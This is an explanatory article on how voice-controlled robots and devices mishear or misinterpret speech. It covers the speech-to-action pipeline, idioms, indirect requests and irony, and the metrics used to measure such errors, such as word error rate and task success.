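# How robots and other voice-controlled machines misinterpret speech and idiom

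## How a spoken command becomes a robot's action

Voice-controlled machines are robots, cars, drones and household devices that act on what a person says to them. Speech lets people give orders without a control panel, even while their hands and eyes are busy, but it also introduces errors that buttons do not. The machine can get the words wrong, often because of noise, an accent or an unusual name. It can also get every word right and still misunderstand what the speaker meant, which happens with idioms, jokes, hints and the loose phrasing of everyday talk. Either error can make a robot or car move in a way the speaker did not intend, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

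Someone leaving the living room says "kill the lights" to a household robot and wants the lamps off. Gieselmann considers a roughly similar robot in *Comparing Error-Handling Strategies in Human-Human and Human-Robot Dialogues*, one that sets the table, fetches cups and switches lights on and off. To obey the command, the robot's software has to capture the sound, recognise the words, work out what they ask for, find the lamps, plan the movements and carry them out. Errors can arise in these steps. In *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots*, a set of recommendations from a US National Science Foundation workshop, Marge, Espy-Wilson and colleagues (2021) argue that building such a system is much harder than plugging together off-the-shelf modules.

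### Capturing the sound

A robot's microphone picks up the speaker along with other people in the room, echoes, background noise and the robot's own voice. Marge and colleagues add that the robot's motors make noise and that sound sources shift position relative to the robot as it drives around, problems that a stationary smart speaker mostly doesn't have.

A component called the end-pointer has to cut the stretch that contains the command out of this mixture. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005), an analysis of a telephone system for booking meeting rooms, lists the end-pointer as a separate source of error because it can cut an utterance short or pass on an empty one. Suppose the speaker says "kill the lights", pauses to think, and adds "in the hall". If the end-pointer stops at the pause, the robot receives an order to turn off every light in the house, and the result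 is wrong even if every later stage works perfectly.

The robot model that Zhao, Ding and colleagues describe in *VLAS* (2025) first turns a recording into a spectrogram, a table of numbers that gives the strength of the sound in each of 80 frequency bands from moment to moment.

### Choosing the words

A speech recogniser is the software that turns recorded speech into written words. The classic method is a search. Maas (2022), in *Lecture 8*, of a Stanford course on spoken language processing, puts it simply: go through the possible sentences and pick the one that is most probable given the waveform. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two parts that are easier to estimate:

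P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

P(sound | words) measures how likely the recording would be if someone had spoken a given sentence. P(words) measures how likely anyone is to say that sentence at all, regardless of the recording, and engineers estimate it from large collections of text. The recogniser multiplies the two and keeps the sentence with the highest product.

Favoring common phrases works well most of the time, since people mostly say common things, but it can fail when someone says something unusual. For example, a robot in a pottery workshop might ask which lights to turn on, and a potter might answer "kiln lights". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recording fits "kiln lights" four times as well as "kill the lights", but "kill the lights" is two hundred times as common in text. The system then favors "kill the lights" by fifty to one, and the robot receives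 an instruction to turn the lights off.

Newer recognisers do both jobs in one neural network. As Huber and Waibel explain in *How to Recognize New Words* (2026), such a network writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it estimates

P(next token | tokens so far, sound)

and the recogniser looks for the sequence whose probabilities multiply to the largest product. There is no separate score for common phrases any more, but the pull towards them remains, because the network learned from speech in which some sequences turn up constantly and others hardly ever. After "kill the", the word "lights" is so expected that even a blurred recording will do. "Kiln" needs a clear one. The imbalance in the training data is steep. In the data behind *OWSM-Biasing* (2025), which proposes a remedy for missed rare words, "the" and "and" each occur more than 100,000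 times, while 90% of the words occur fewer than 100 times.

Huber and Waibel point out that names, product codes and technical terms often carry most of a sentence's meaning, yet are so infrequent that mistakes on them barely change the word error rate, the usual count of wrong words. One remedy is to give the recogniser a list of words to expect, which for the potter's robot could include "kiln". Kwok and Yip (2025), in *Efficient Trie-based Biasing using K-step Prediction for Rare Word Recognition*, describe a common version in which the software adds bonus points to a fragment such as "Bon" because it may be the start of the listed name "Bonham", and removes them if the name never appears.

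The situation can also affect which words a speaker is likely to use. Marge and colleagues note that when a robot has just started to move, "stop", "wait" and "no" become more likely and "pick" or "lift" less likely. They recommend recognisers that accept this kind of information from the rest of the robot and update it continuously.

### Working out what the words ask for

Even when the recogniser transcribes "kill the lights" correctly, the robot still needs the request in a form it can act on. In *Robust Natural Language Dialogues for Instruction Tasks*, Scheutz presents the DIARC robot system, which produces such a form. A person tells the robot to turn around and go to, "ah, first, no", the end of the hallway, and then mentions that it has about seven minutes. The software removes the filler and the abandoned word "first", produces one action for the turn and another for the drive to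 the end of the current hallway, and attaches a goal that expires after seven minutes.

The equivalent for "kill the lights" would be something like off(lights). Producing it takes more than vocabulary. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) tests models that take in sound and images together. Its tasks include deciding whom to respond to, inferring unstated needs, combining a revised request with the parts of the earlier one that still hold, and judging whether the goal is clear enough to act on.

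Older systems relied on a hand-written list of the phrasings they could handle, called a grammar. The room-booking system of Bohus and Rudnicky accepted "cancel reservation" and "delete reservation" but could not handle "erase reservation". A lamp controller of that kind would fail on "kill the lights". A language model has been trained on many uses of the phrase and will usually propose a reading, which is an improvement if the reading is right. If the model takes "kill" literally, the request becomes one to destroy the lamps. Theories of idiom, covered next, address why people settle on the figurative sense so easily.

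### Finding the lights

The robot also has to tie the words "the lights" to particular objects in its surroundings, which roboticists call grounding. This is difficult, according to Marge and colleagues, because a robot's internal model of a room is never fully accurate and never matches the person's.

In the logic that Scheutz uses, "the yellow block" means that exactly one object is both yellow and a block:

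∃x [yellow(x) ∧ block(x) ∧ ∀y (yellow(y) ∧ block(y) → x = y)]

If two yellow blocks are in view, "the yellow block" doesn't identify a single object, so the robot asks "Which one?" The plural "the yellow blocks" refers to everything in the robot's visual memory that fits the description, written as the set {x | yellow(x) ∧ block(x)}, and the robot goes through that set item by item.

Applying this to "the lights" causes a problem, because the set includes the heat lamp over the tortoise as well as the ceiling lamp and the reading lamp. The plural doesn't require a unique match, so the machine doesn't ask which lights the speaker means. It turns them all off, and the tortoise gets cold.

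### Planning and moving

Next, the robot needs to plan a sequence of steps. Some systems choose steps from a fixed menu. *Instruct2Act* (2026) breaks a request into sub-actions such as reach, grasp, lift, tilt and wipe, and a second module turns each one into precise control commands. A menu keeps the plan readable, but if it has no action for pressing a switch, the robot cannot turn off a lamp, however well it understood the request. The robot may also put the steps in the wrong order. For example, a robot that steers by camera may be unable to find the other lamps if it turns off the brightest one first.

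Large robot models compute too slowly to decide each small motion separately as the robot carries out the plan, so they produce a short run of movements, called a chunk, and play it through. During a chunk, new sights and sounds cannot change the commands already on their way to the motors. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this gap the Blind Execution Interval in *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm*. A brief sound may be over before the model next takes in any input. If the speaker calls out "not that one!" while the arm is swinging towards the heat lamp, the correction may come too late, or the model may not take it into account in its next decision. Running the model more often shortens the gap, but sensing and computing always take some time.

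### Three designs

Builders divide these stages among components in different ways, and the division settles how much of the speaker's voice gets through.

In a cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a separate model interprets it. In many recent robots, that model is a language-model planner, which selects and orders skills the robot already has. *Instruct2Act* works much like this for spoken input, using Whisper as the recogniser. A person can read the transcript, a program can check it, and the robot can repeat it back before acting. But Zhao and colleagues list identity, emotion and intonation among the things that transcription can lose. In their example, "Please pick up my cup", the text doesn't show whose cup it is.

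Tone can matter more than words. An "oops" may mark a slip that the robot can ignore or a surprise that calls for a new plan, and Marge and colleagues observe that only the delivery may tell them apart. In recordings of people directing each other through a building, Scheutz found that a short "okay" meant "got it", a stretched one marked an action just finished, and a rising one meant "tell me more". A plain transcript shows the same word each time. It can also lose hesitation, so when someone says "kill the… lights?" while looking around for a sleeping child, the planner may receive "kill the lights".

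A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces the planner and its menu with a single neural network, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In the format that Zhao and colleagues use, one step of movement is seven numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The network processes the image and the words together, so the scene can help it work out what "the lights" refers to. Most VLAs take only text, though. *End-to-End Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls such models "deaf" and "mute" because they take in no sound and cannot answer back. Spoken instructions therefore have to go through a recogniser first, which brings back the losses of the cascade. A VLA's output is also harder to check than a planner's. A planner can print `off(lamp_2)` before the robot moves, but a bystander can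 learn very little from seven numbers.

A speech-conditioned model works directly from the audio, without a transcript. *From Instruction to Event* (2026) credits such models with keeping tone and emotion. Their structure makes that possible, but whether it happens depends on the training. The model that Nan, Zhao and colleagues present in *Late Breaking Results* (2026) compresses each recording into 32 tokens and feeds them to a vision-language-action (VLA) model. In the first stage of training, its developers used synthetic voices and rewarded the model for matching what the original, text-fed network computes from the correct transcript. Nothing in that stage rewards it for telling a nervous "kill the lights" from a confident one, so the difference may well be lost. Zhao and colleagues handle the speaker's identity separately. Their system extracts a voiceprint, looks up the speaker in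 a database and passes what it finds to the model, which can then pick the speaker's own cup.

A robot that acts on speech without first transcribing it leaves no written record of whether it misheard the words or misunderstood them when it does the wrong thing.

### Misunderstanding and non-understanding

All the failures so far end in either non-understanding or misunderstanding, terms that come from research on human conversation. *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings* (Hirst, McRoy and colleagues, 1994) defines non-understanding as a failure to find any complete and unique interpretation, either because the listener finds none or because the listener finds several and cannot choose between them. The listener is aware of this failure. In a misunderstanding, the listener reaches an interpretation that seems complete and correct but is not the one the speaker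 intended, and does not notice the error, at least at first.

Bohus and Rudnicky apply the distinction to machines. A system can, by definition, detect a non-understanding, but detecting a misunderstanding is itself a central problem. The grammar without "kill" and the two yellow blocks lead to non-understandings, while the truncated command, the potter's "kiln" and the tortoise's lamp are misunderstandings.

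In a machine that moves, a misunderstanding is usually more dangerous than a non-understanding. When a robot can't interpret a command, it has no action to perform, so it can stay where it is and ask. After a misunderstanding, it goes straight on to plan and move, and the first sign of the error may be the movement itself, which sometimes can't be undone. When a booking system mistakes Thursday for Friday, the caller can hear the wrong day and object before any harm is done. But if a car mistakes a request to turn off its cabin lights for one to turn off its headlamps, the driver has only a second or two to react, in the dark.

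The command "stop" is the exception. If a moving robot fails to recognize it, continuing to move is dangerous, even though the software can detect that recognition failed.

The choice of design affects which error is more likely. A grammar rejects any command it does not cover, but a VLA has no such check by default and can act on a garbled instruction as readily as a clear one, so some non-understandings may become misunderstandings. Wang and colleagues write that existing robot tasks generally assume that instructions are reasonable and feasible. They trained their own model to reject defective instructions and to stop an action when someone says "Pause here", which it can do because it keeps listening while it moves.

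## Why idioms, jokes and informal speech are hard to interpret

A robot that recognizes every word of a command still has to choose among the command's possible meanings. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have spent more than half a century studying how people make this choice, and their theories suggest where a machine is likely to go wrong.

### What makes a phrase an idiom

People can understand most phrases, including ones they have never heard before, from the meanings of the words and the way they combine. Linguists call such phrases, like "wash the green mug", compositional. The idiom "kick the bucket" is not compositional because nothing in "kick" or "bucket" suggests dying, so a listener has to have learned the phrase as a unit.

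In many idioms, each part carries a share of the figurative meaning. In "pull strings", the strings are roughly personal connections and pulling them is making use of them. *Idioms* (Nunberg, Sag and Wasow, 1994) separates such phrases, which psychologists call decomposable, from phrases such as "kick the bucket" and "saw logs", whose parts carry none of the figurative meaning. "Kill the lights" is also decomposable. "Kill" means "switch off" and "lights" has its literal meaning, which is why people can also kill the engine or the music.

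When a robot has to find the objects mentioned in a command, it matters whether an idiom refers to a real object. To obey "kill the lights", the robot still has to find some lights, but "throw in the towel" means "give up" and doesn't refer to a towel. Software that tries to match every noun to an object will look for a towel anyway, and in a laundry room it will find one and wrongly treat it as part of the command.

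A dictionary that marked each idiom as decomposable or not would help, but *Processing Idiomatic Expressions* (Tabossi, Fanari and Wolf, 2008) found that speakers disagree about how to classify most idioms. *Characterizing Idioms* (Socolof, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) measures how far the words in a phrase stray from their usual meanings and, separately, how much those unusual meanings depend on the other words being there. Idioms combine both properties, but the two measures are not correlated. Based on these results, the paper suggests that idioms may not need special machinery. If so, a robot's language model could learn "kill the lights" the way it learns any other use of "kill".

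Idioms also differ in whether the literal reading makes sense. "Shoot the breeze" has no clear literal meaning, so a listener can soon rule out a literal reading. "Kick the bucket" does make literal sense, and a cleaning robot may have a bucket in front of it. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gives the example "He is in the grip of a vice", which could mean that the man has a bad habit he can't break or that a tool has caught part of his body. Knowing English isn't enough to tell which is meant, so a robot in a machine shop should also check whether the man is caught in a vice.

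### How people recognise an idiom

Psychologists disagree about when the figurative meaning comes to mind. Their main accounts translate fairly directly into designs for a robot.

Bobrow and Bell (1973) proposed that people keep idioms in a separate mental list. As later researchers usually present the account, a listener tries the literal reading first and turns to the list only if that reading fails. A robot built this way would understand "shoot the breeze", because the literal reading fails. But suppose the robot rattles a vase while dusting a shelf, and its owner shouts "knock it off!" The literal reading works, since there is a vase to knock off, so the robot never checks the list.

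Swinney and Cutler (1979), in *The access and processing of idiomatic expressions*, argue that an idiom is stored in the ordinary mental dictionary like a long word. In their view, the listener looks it up while working out the literal meaning, and the look-up usually finishes first. In their two experiments, people judged as fast as they could whether strings of words were acceptable English phrases. They were faster on idioms than on matched ordinary phrases, whatever the kind of idiom and whether or not they knew the material contained any. If people had to try and reject a literal reading first, idioms should have taken longer. Gibbs (1980) went further, arguing that people can skip the literal reading altogether.

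Tabossi and Cacciari doubt that people's judgements about language, such as whether a phrase is acceptable, can capture the fast processes by which they understand it. In *The comprehension of idioms*, Cacciari and Tabossi (1988) instead had people listen to a sentence containing an idiom and then decide whether a string of letters was a word. People decide faster when the word relates to a meaning they already have in mind, so the timing shows which meaning is active.

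The answer depended on how early listeners could recognise the idiom. When they could predict it before the end, they responded faster to words related to its figurative meaning. When they could recognise it only at the last word, they responded faster to words related to that word's literal meaning. In that case, the figurative meaning had an effect only when the string of letters appeared 300 milliseconds later. Cacciari and Tabossi conclude that people process an idiom literally until they have heard enough to identify it, and only then recall its figurative meaning.

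If this is right, robots that save time by moving before the speaker has finished risk acting on the wrong meaning. In "knock it off", the first two words are an order to hit something, until "off" changes the meaning to "stop".

All these accounts assume that the listener already knows the idiom. A person hearing a regional or new phrase for the first time has no remembered meaning to look up, and neither does a robot if the phrase isn't in its list.

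### Indirect requests

People often make requests without using the form of a request. In *Indirect speech acts*, Searle (1979) describes speakers who mean what they say but also mean something more. For example, "I want you to do it" states the speaker's wishes, but it is mainly a request.

Searle explains how this works by looking at what a request requires. The listener has to be able to do the thing, which he calls a preparatory condition, and the speaker has to want it done, which he calls a sincerity condition. Speakers can make a request by asking about one of these conditions or by stating that it holds. Take "Can you turn on the lights?", said to a household robot. Following Searle's reasoning, the robot would need to go through roughly these steps:

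1. The speaker has asked whether I can turn on the lights.
2. The speaker is cooperating with me, so the question has some point.
3. The speaker has seen me turn on the lights every evening and already knows the answer.
4. The point is therefore probably something other than finding out.
5. Being able to turn on the lights is a condition for being asked to do it, and the room is dark. The speaker is probably asking me to do it.

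A robot that takes a request phrased as a question literally answers "yes" and stays where it is. In an experiment reported in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018) had a hidden operator make a robot take indirect requests at face value. They sorted the requests by Searle's conditions and wrote a literal reply for each. Each reply ended by asking the person for an order, even though the person had just given one indirectly.

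| Form of request | What it asks about or states | Literal reply in the experiment of Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Could you…?" | The robot's ability | "Yes, I am able to do that." |
| "You can…" | The robot's ability | "Thank you, but I am already aware of my capabilities." |
| "I need you to…" | The speaker's wish | "Thank you for sharing that interesting fact." |
| "Could I get…?" | Whether the speaker may have it | "Yes, that is permissible." |

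The third step is less reliable with robots than with people. Diners know that their neighbours can pass the salt, but the owner of a new robot may not know what it can do. "Can you climb stairs?" could be a real question, and a robot that treats it as a request may try to climb them and fall.

A simpler theory doesn't require the chain of reasoning. In *Indirect Speech Acts*, Ruytenbeek reports the linguist Jerrold Sadock's view that "Can you close the window?" is just ambiguous and can mean either a question or a request. Sadock's evidence includes the word "please", because "Can you please close the window?" can only be a request. On this view, a robot could identify requests using a list of request forms and a few cues. But Ruytenbeek doubts that the idea extends much beyond "can" and "will", and it wouldn't help a robot interpret hints.

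### Hints

"It's dark in here" contains no mention of lamps and no form that marks a request. Grice's theory explains how a listener can still get from it to turning on the lights. He starts from what he calls the cooperative principle, the expectation that people make the contribution that the conversation requires at that point. Under it he places more specific rules, or maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
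- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a further meaning that would fit with the speaker being cooperative. Grice calls this further meaning a conversational implicature. Suppose someone sits down with a book and tells the robot that it's dark. The robot's camera has already registered that, so the remark gives it no useful information and must have another purpose if the speaker is being cooperative. The speaker has a book, the robot controls the lamps, and the speaker can expect the robot to make the connection, so the robot should turn on a lamp.

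"It's dark in here" may be praise when it comes from someone settling down to watch a film. Even in context, a remark may have more than one plausible meaning. Grice's opening example is a man who says of a friend with a new job in a bank that "he hasn't been to prison yet". This could imply that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are treacherous, and Grice notes that the listener might well have to ask which. A robot that hears "it's dark in here" near a lamp and a closed curtain may also have to ask whether to turn on the lamp or open the curtain.

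### Irony and jokes

An ironic speaker breaks a maxim openly, which Grice calls flouting, and relies on the listener to notice, whereas someone who breaks one quietly, as a liar does, may mislead the listener. If a robot drops a plate and its owner says "Great. Drop another one", the owner expects the robot not to take the words literally, because no sensible person would mean them that way.

"Great" fits Grice's theory because it is plainly false. "Drop another one" is harder to explain, because an order is neither true nor false and so can't break the rule against saying false things. Grice acknowledges that he wrote his maxims for exchanging information and that they need broadening to cover directing other people's actions. Searle's conditions help here because they require someone who gives a sincere order to want it carried out, and this speaker doesn't want a second plate broken.

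To infer that its owner's "great" is ironic, a robot has to know that it broke a plate and that the owner minds. If its sensors missed the crash, "great" looks like ordinary praise. Tone of voice may reveal the irony, but some people speak deadpan, and a transcript doesn't record tone. An idiom's figurative meaning can be stored in advance, but the listener has to work out an ironic meaning from the situation each time.

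Jokes are also hard to interpret because the right response is often to do nothing. "If Uncle Bert starts singing again, throw him out of the window" has a clear condition and action, and an identifiable uncle, so software that converts every instruction into an action will treat it as a real command.

### Informal speech

In everyday speech, people leave out whatever they think the listener can fill in. In one of Williams and colleagues' tasks, participants told a robot which towers of cans to knock down. The robot accepted "red tower" as a complete command, which was safe because knocking down towers was its only job. If someone says "red mug" to a household robot, they could mean that it should fetch the mug, wash it or put it away, unless the robot has just asked "Which one would you like?"

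Words like "that" and "there" often depend on gestures. Someone who says "Put that there" points to show which object and place they mean. The robot has to match each word to the right gesture, so it needs to know when the speaker said the word and where they were pointing at that moment. A plain transcript leaves out both the timing and the gestures.

Quantities can be just as vague. "Pass me some screws" gives no number, but the speaker may need a specific one. Grice, who treats talk as a kind of cooperative action, observes that someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. The robot has to work out the number from the job, perhaps by counting the screw holes.

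Slang, like idiom, can't always be taken literally. "Nuke the soup" means to heat it in a microwave. Slang also changes faster than idiom and varies more between groups, so a model trained on text from before an expression caught on, or from people who don't use it, has few examples to learn from.

Speakers also correct themselves mid-sentence. In "put the cup next to the plate, no, the bowl", "the bowl" could replace either "the plate" or "the cup", so the speaker may want the cup next to the bowl or the bowl next to the plate. Even a perfect transcript doesn't resolve this, and neither does deleting the "no". The speaker's stress or glance might settle it, as might seeing that the cup is already next to the bowl.

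### Common ground

Many of these shortcuts depend on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people share and know that they share. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe conversation as a joint effort to build this common ground. One person says something, and the other shows that they have understood, perhaps by nodding, saying "uh-huh" or giving a reply that fits. They can move on once both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. A passing remark needs little confirmation, while a phone number may need repeating digit by digit. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding, but in robotics the same term refers to linking words to objects.

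A housemate would understand "Put it in the usual place", but a robot that arrived this morning has no information about which place is meant. The problem gets worse if the robot says "okay" to every command, because its owner takes this as a sign of understanding and bases later instructions on it. If the robot has interpreted "the usual place" for a letter as the bin, and the owner then says "put the others there, too", it will throw away the rest of the post.

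### Two opposite errors

These theories suggest that a robot can make two kinds of mistake with idioms. It can take an idiom literally, as when its owner says "knock it off" and it pushes the vase off the shelf. It can also take a literal phrase as an idiom. Suppose a robot is mopping the bathroom floor while the bath fills, and someone calls out "pull the plug!" The speaker wants the robot to drain the bath, but "pull the plug" can also mean to put an end to something, so the robot stops mopping and the bath keeps filling. In both cases the robot finds a meaning for the phrase, so it doesn't notice that it has misunderstood.

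Making a robot less likely to take idioms literally can make it more likely to mistake literal commands for idioms. A robot taught that "knock it off" means "stop" won't respond by knocking over a vase, but it may ignore someone who wants it to knock a spider off a lampshade. A camera helps only some of the time. If someone says "pull the plug" and no plug is in sight, the literal reading is less likely. But a vase that happens to be nearby makes the literal reading of "knock it off" seem plausible even when the speaker means "stop".

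When the robot can't be sure, the better choice depends on the damage as well as the odds. Let p be the probability that the speaker means the idiom. Acting on the idiom is the better bet only when

p × (damage from wrongly acting literally) > (1 − p) × (damage from wrongly acting on the idiom)

Suppose a robot hears "pull the plug" while a bath is filling, and can't tell whether the speaker means the bath plug or is using the idiom for ending something. Pulling the plug by mistake wastes a bath, while leaving it in by mistake causes a flood. If the flood is 99 times as bad as the wasted bath, the robot should leave the plug in only if it is more than 99% sure the speaker meant the idiom. It can also ask the speaker while the water is still low.

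### What theory leaves open

None of this establishes how often people talk to robots in these ways. Searle and Grice explain how hints work, but a person who sees the robot as an appliance may just give it orders. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that people may not feel bound by the same social rules with a robot as with each other.

The theories describe human listeners, and a language model may interpret idioms differently. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal workings of several small models. The researchers gave the models unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", where "old" fits the figurative reading and "angry" the literal one. Disabling parts of the models' first few layers made figurative endings less likely and literal endings more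 likely, which suggests that those layers retrieve the idiom's meaning. The literal reading remained available by another route through the network. A robot running such a model could therefore have both readings of "knock it off" available, but the experiment involved only text and does not show which one the robot would act on.

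## How misunderstandings are measured

Testers measure how often a machine misunderstands people by comparing its output with the correct output. They can check the transcript, or wait until the robot has finished moving and check what it did. Checking the transcript is easier, but it counts many errors that make no difference. The robot's actions are closer to what matters, but errors at that stage also include failures that aren't misunderstandings, such as a dropped cup or frozen software.

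### Wrong words

The word error rate (WER) compares the recogniser's transcript with a correct one. Software lines up the two and counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). It then divides the total by N, the number of words the person actually said:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight, so a harmless transcript can score worse than a dangerous one. If a technician tells a robot "do not open the valve" and the recogniser outputs "do open the valve", one of the five words is missing. The WER is 1/5, or 20%, but the robot has received the opposite order. If another technician says "um could you open the valve please" and the recogniser outputs "could you open valve", three of the seven words are missing. The WER is 3/7, or 43%, but the robot still opens the valve as asked.

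Researchers usually calculate word error rate (WER) by dividing the total errors in a test by the total words, which hides errors in short commands. If someone shouts "stop" and the recogniser writes "shop", the WER for that command is 100%, but the mistake adds only a hundredth of a percentage point to the WER of a 10,000-word test.

Before counting errors, testers normalise both transcripts so that recognisers aren't penalised for differences in style. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a public comparison of 86 recognisers, removes capitals, punctuation and fillers, and standardises spellings and numbers so that "zero" matches "0". Dropping "um" from the second technician's request leaves six words, two of them missing from the recogniser's transcript, so the WER falls from 3/7 to 2/6, or 33%, although the recogniser is no better. Normalisation also means that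 a recogniser gets no credit for transcribing a hesitation, which may be the only sign in the transcript that the speaker is unsure.

The character error rate counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) showed people a correct English transcript and two automatic ones, and asked which automatic one was better. When everyone agreed, WER gave the better score to the transcript they chose 75.5% of the time, and the character error rate did so 86.3% of the time. *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (2026) reports the same ranking for French, with 62.5% for WER and 74.8% for the character error rate. But these people judged how well a transcript reads and keeps its meaning, not what a robot might do with it. The character error rate also fails on the valve example, where, with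 spaces included, it is 19% for the reversed order and 41% for the harmless request.

### Wrong meaning

Other scores try to measure how much of the meaning a transcript keeps. A common method uses a language model to turn each transcript into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then measures the angle between the two lists:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the lists a and b point in the same direction. SemDist, a score of this type, agreed with people most often in the study by Sharma and colleagues, but its lead over the character error rate was small enough to be due to chance. The weakness of embeddings is that sentences about the same thing tend to get similar numbers, even when they give opposite instructions, such as "do open the valve" and "do not open the valve".

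Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, tested such scores on transcript errors that five people had marked as changing the meaning or not. BERTScore, which also relies on embeddings, flagged 91% of the errors that changed the meaning, but only 21% of the errors it flagged did so. Their own method cuts the transcript into short segments and has a language model answer set questions about each error, using the surrounding sentences as context. Fixed rules then use the answers to decide whether the error changes the meaning. The method flagged 83% of the errors that changed the meaning, and 86% of the errors it flagged did so.

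The researchers then calculate an error rate that counts only the mistakes that change the meaning. In one of their examples, a recogniser dropped the "not" from "you have not changed the story", which gave it a word error rate (WER) of 8%. Another kept the "not" but added "uh, well" to the sentence, and its WER was 17%. On the meaning-based rate, the first scored 8% and the second 0%.

Medicine has the same problem, since a lost or added "not" can reverse a symptom. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians read 298 faulty transcripts of patients' speech and judge whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER matched these judgements poorly. Embedding-based and similar scores did somewhat better, but not well enough to rely on. A language model with instructions tuned for the task matched the clinicians' agreed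 verdict on 90% of 50 test cases. Before discussing their differences, the clinicians had agreed on only 79% of the transcripts, which limits how exact such a score can be.

Even a score based on meaning doesn't measure how much an error matters in a particular situation. Hearing "open the valves" as "open the valve" is a small change, but how serious it is depends on what is behind the other valve. These scores also need a correct transcript for comparison, so they are useful in testing but can't be used to catch errors while a robot is working.

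### Wrong orders

The next set of measures evaluates the request that the software produces from the transcript. Intent accuracy is the share of requests for which the system identifies the right kind of action, or intent, such as turning something down. Slot accuracy is the share of details, or slots, that it fills in correctly, such as which device and which room.

*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example of each error. One system mistook "Heat down" for "Feet down" and produced a command to deactivate the feet. Another identified the right action but wrote "rock" when the speaker had said "rap".

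Intent and slot scores measure only what the test's designers labeled. If the labels cover opening valves but not timing, a system can score perfectly on "open the valve once the pressure drops" while ignoring the pressure condition.

Many newer assistants write a call to a piece of software, such as set_temp(22). Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceAgentBench*, check separately whether the assistant chose the right tool, wrote the call in a valid format and filled in the right values. The separation is useful because the scores can be far apart. Their best system on English requests chose the right tools 95% of the time but filled in the right values only 61% of the time. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, use a single stricter figure, joint call accuracy:

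(correct calls + correct decisions to make no call) / all requests

If the correct heating setting is 22 degrees, a call that sets it to 23 is scored as just as wrong as one that sets it to 32. *ReLI* (2025), which tests robots on instructions in many languages, gives extra weight to wrong numbers and places because they can spoil an otherwise sensible command, but this weighting doesn't measure how far off a number is either.

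A machine can also score lower on call accuracy for being careful. *Spoken Function Calling* (2026) lists replying with a question instead of a call as a failure to follow instructions, but asking which valve is meant may be the best reply for a robot standing in front of two.

### Whether word errors predict wrong orders

WER is widely used, and on average it predicts these later failures fairly well. *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in Persian, found that models with a lower WER were better at tasks that depend on the exact words, including detecting intent. Wang and colleagues tried three recognisers with WERs of 6.3%, 7.2% and 8.1%. A language model working from their transcripts got 74.9%, 73.2% and 71.9% of its calls right, compared with 82.3% when it received correct transcripts.

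Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, found a similar pattern by adding noise to spoken questions. When the speech was 5 decibels stronger than the noise, the recogniser got 7% of the characters wrong, and language models kept 96% of the score they achieved on correct text. When the noise was 10 decibels stronger than the speech, the recogniser got half the characters wrong, and the models kept 67%. Weak and strong language models lost about the same share of their scores, which suggests that a better model can't do much to recover words the recogniser got wrong.

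For a single command, the number of wrong words is a much worse guide. Wang and colleagues took correct transcripts of 210 requests and changed one word at a time, so each altered version had exactly one error. Changing a word like "the" lowered the share of correct calls by 2.9 percentage points. Changing a name lowered it by 17.1 points, a number by 21.9 and a negation by 25.7.

They then tried to predict which of the altered transcripts would lead to a wrong call. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on simple facts, such as the share of words changed and sentence length, scored 0.62. Adding scores for meaning and the role of the changed word raised the result to 0.78. The altered transcripts were artificial and the main language model was small, so the exact figures may not hold for other systems.

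Their breakdown of the errors also helps distinguish misunderstanding from non-understanding. The altered words made 216 previously correct calls wrong. In about a quarter of these, the new call was malformed or had missing or invalid parts, which ordinary software can detect. In two-thirds, the call named the wrong tool or contained a wrong value, and a robot would be unlikely to reject it.

Tolerance for errors also depends on the task. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, found that language models could summarise meetings with little loss of quality until the WER reached roughly 20%. The meetings ran to hundreds of remarks, so a word lost in one place could appear again in another, whereas a five-word command has no such repetition. In the same study, correcting names helped much more than correcting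 verbs. This is unlikely to hold for robots, since "open the valve" and "close the valve" differ only in the verb.

Word error rate (WER) is a reasonable way to compare recognisers over thousands of commands when their accuracy differs widely, but it is little help in predicting which commands will go wrong. It can also mislead when two recognisers have similar rates. Gu and colleagues compared one recogniser with a WER of 9.6% and another with 11.1%, and the second made slightly fewer errors that changed the meaning.

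### Wrong actions

The task success rate is the share of attempts in which the machine does what the person asked. The rate depends on what counts as success. *ManipScope* (2026) counts running out of time as a failure. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) requires the robot to reach the goal and obey limits on how it does the job. Without such limits, an attempt could count as a success even if the robot knocked over a technician on its way to the right valve.

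A low success rate doesn't show that a robot misunderstands people. The robot in *Instruct2Act* failed in 8 of 80 trials. Three of the failures were problems with carrying out the action, such as seeing or gripping badly, and another three were system faults, such as the robot freezing.

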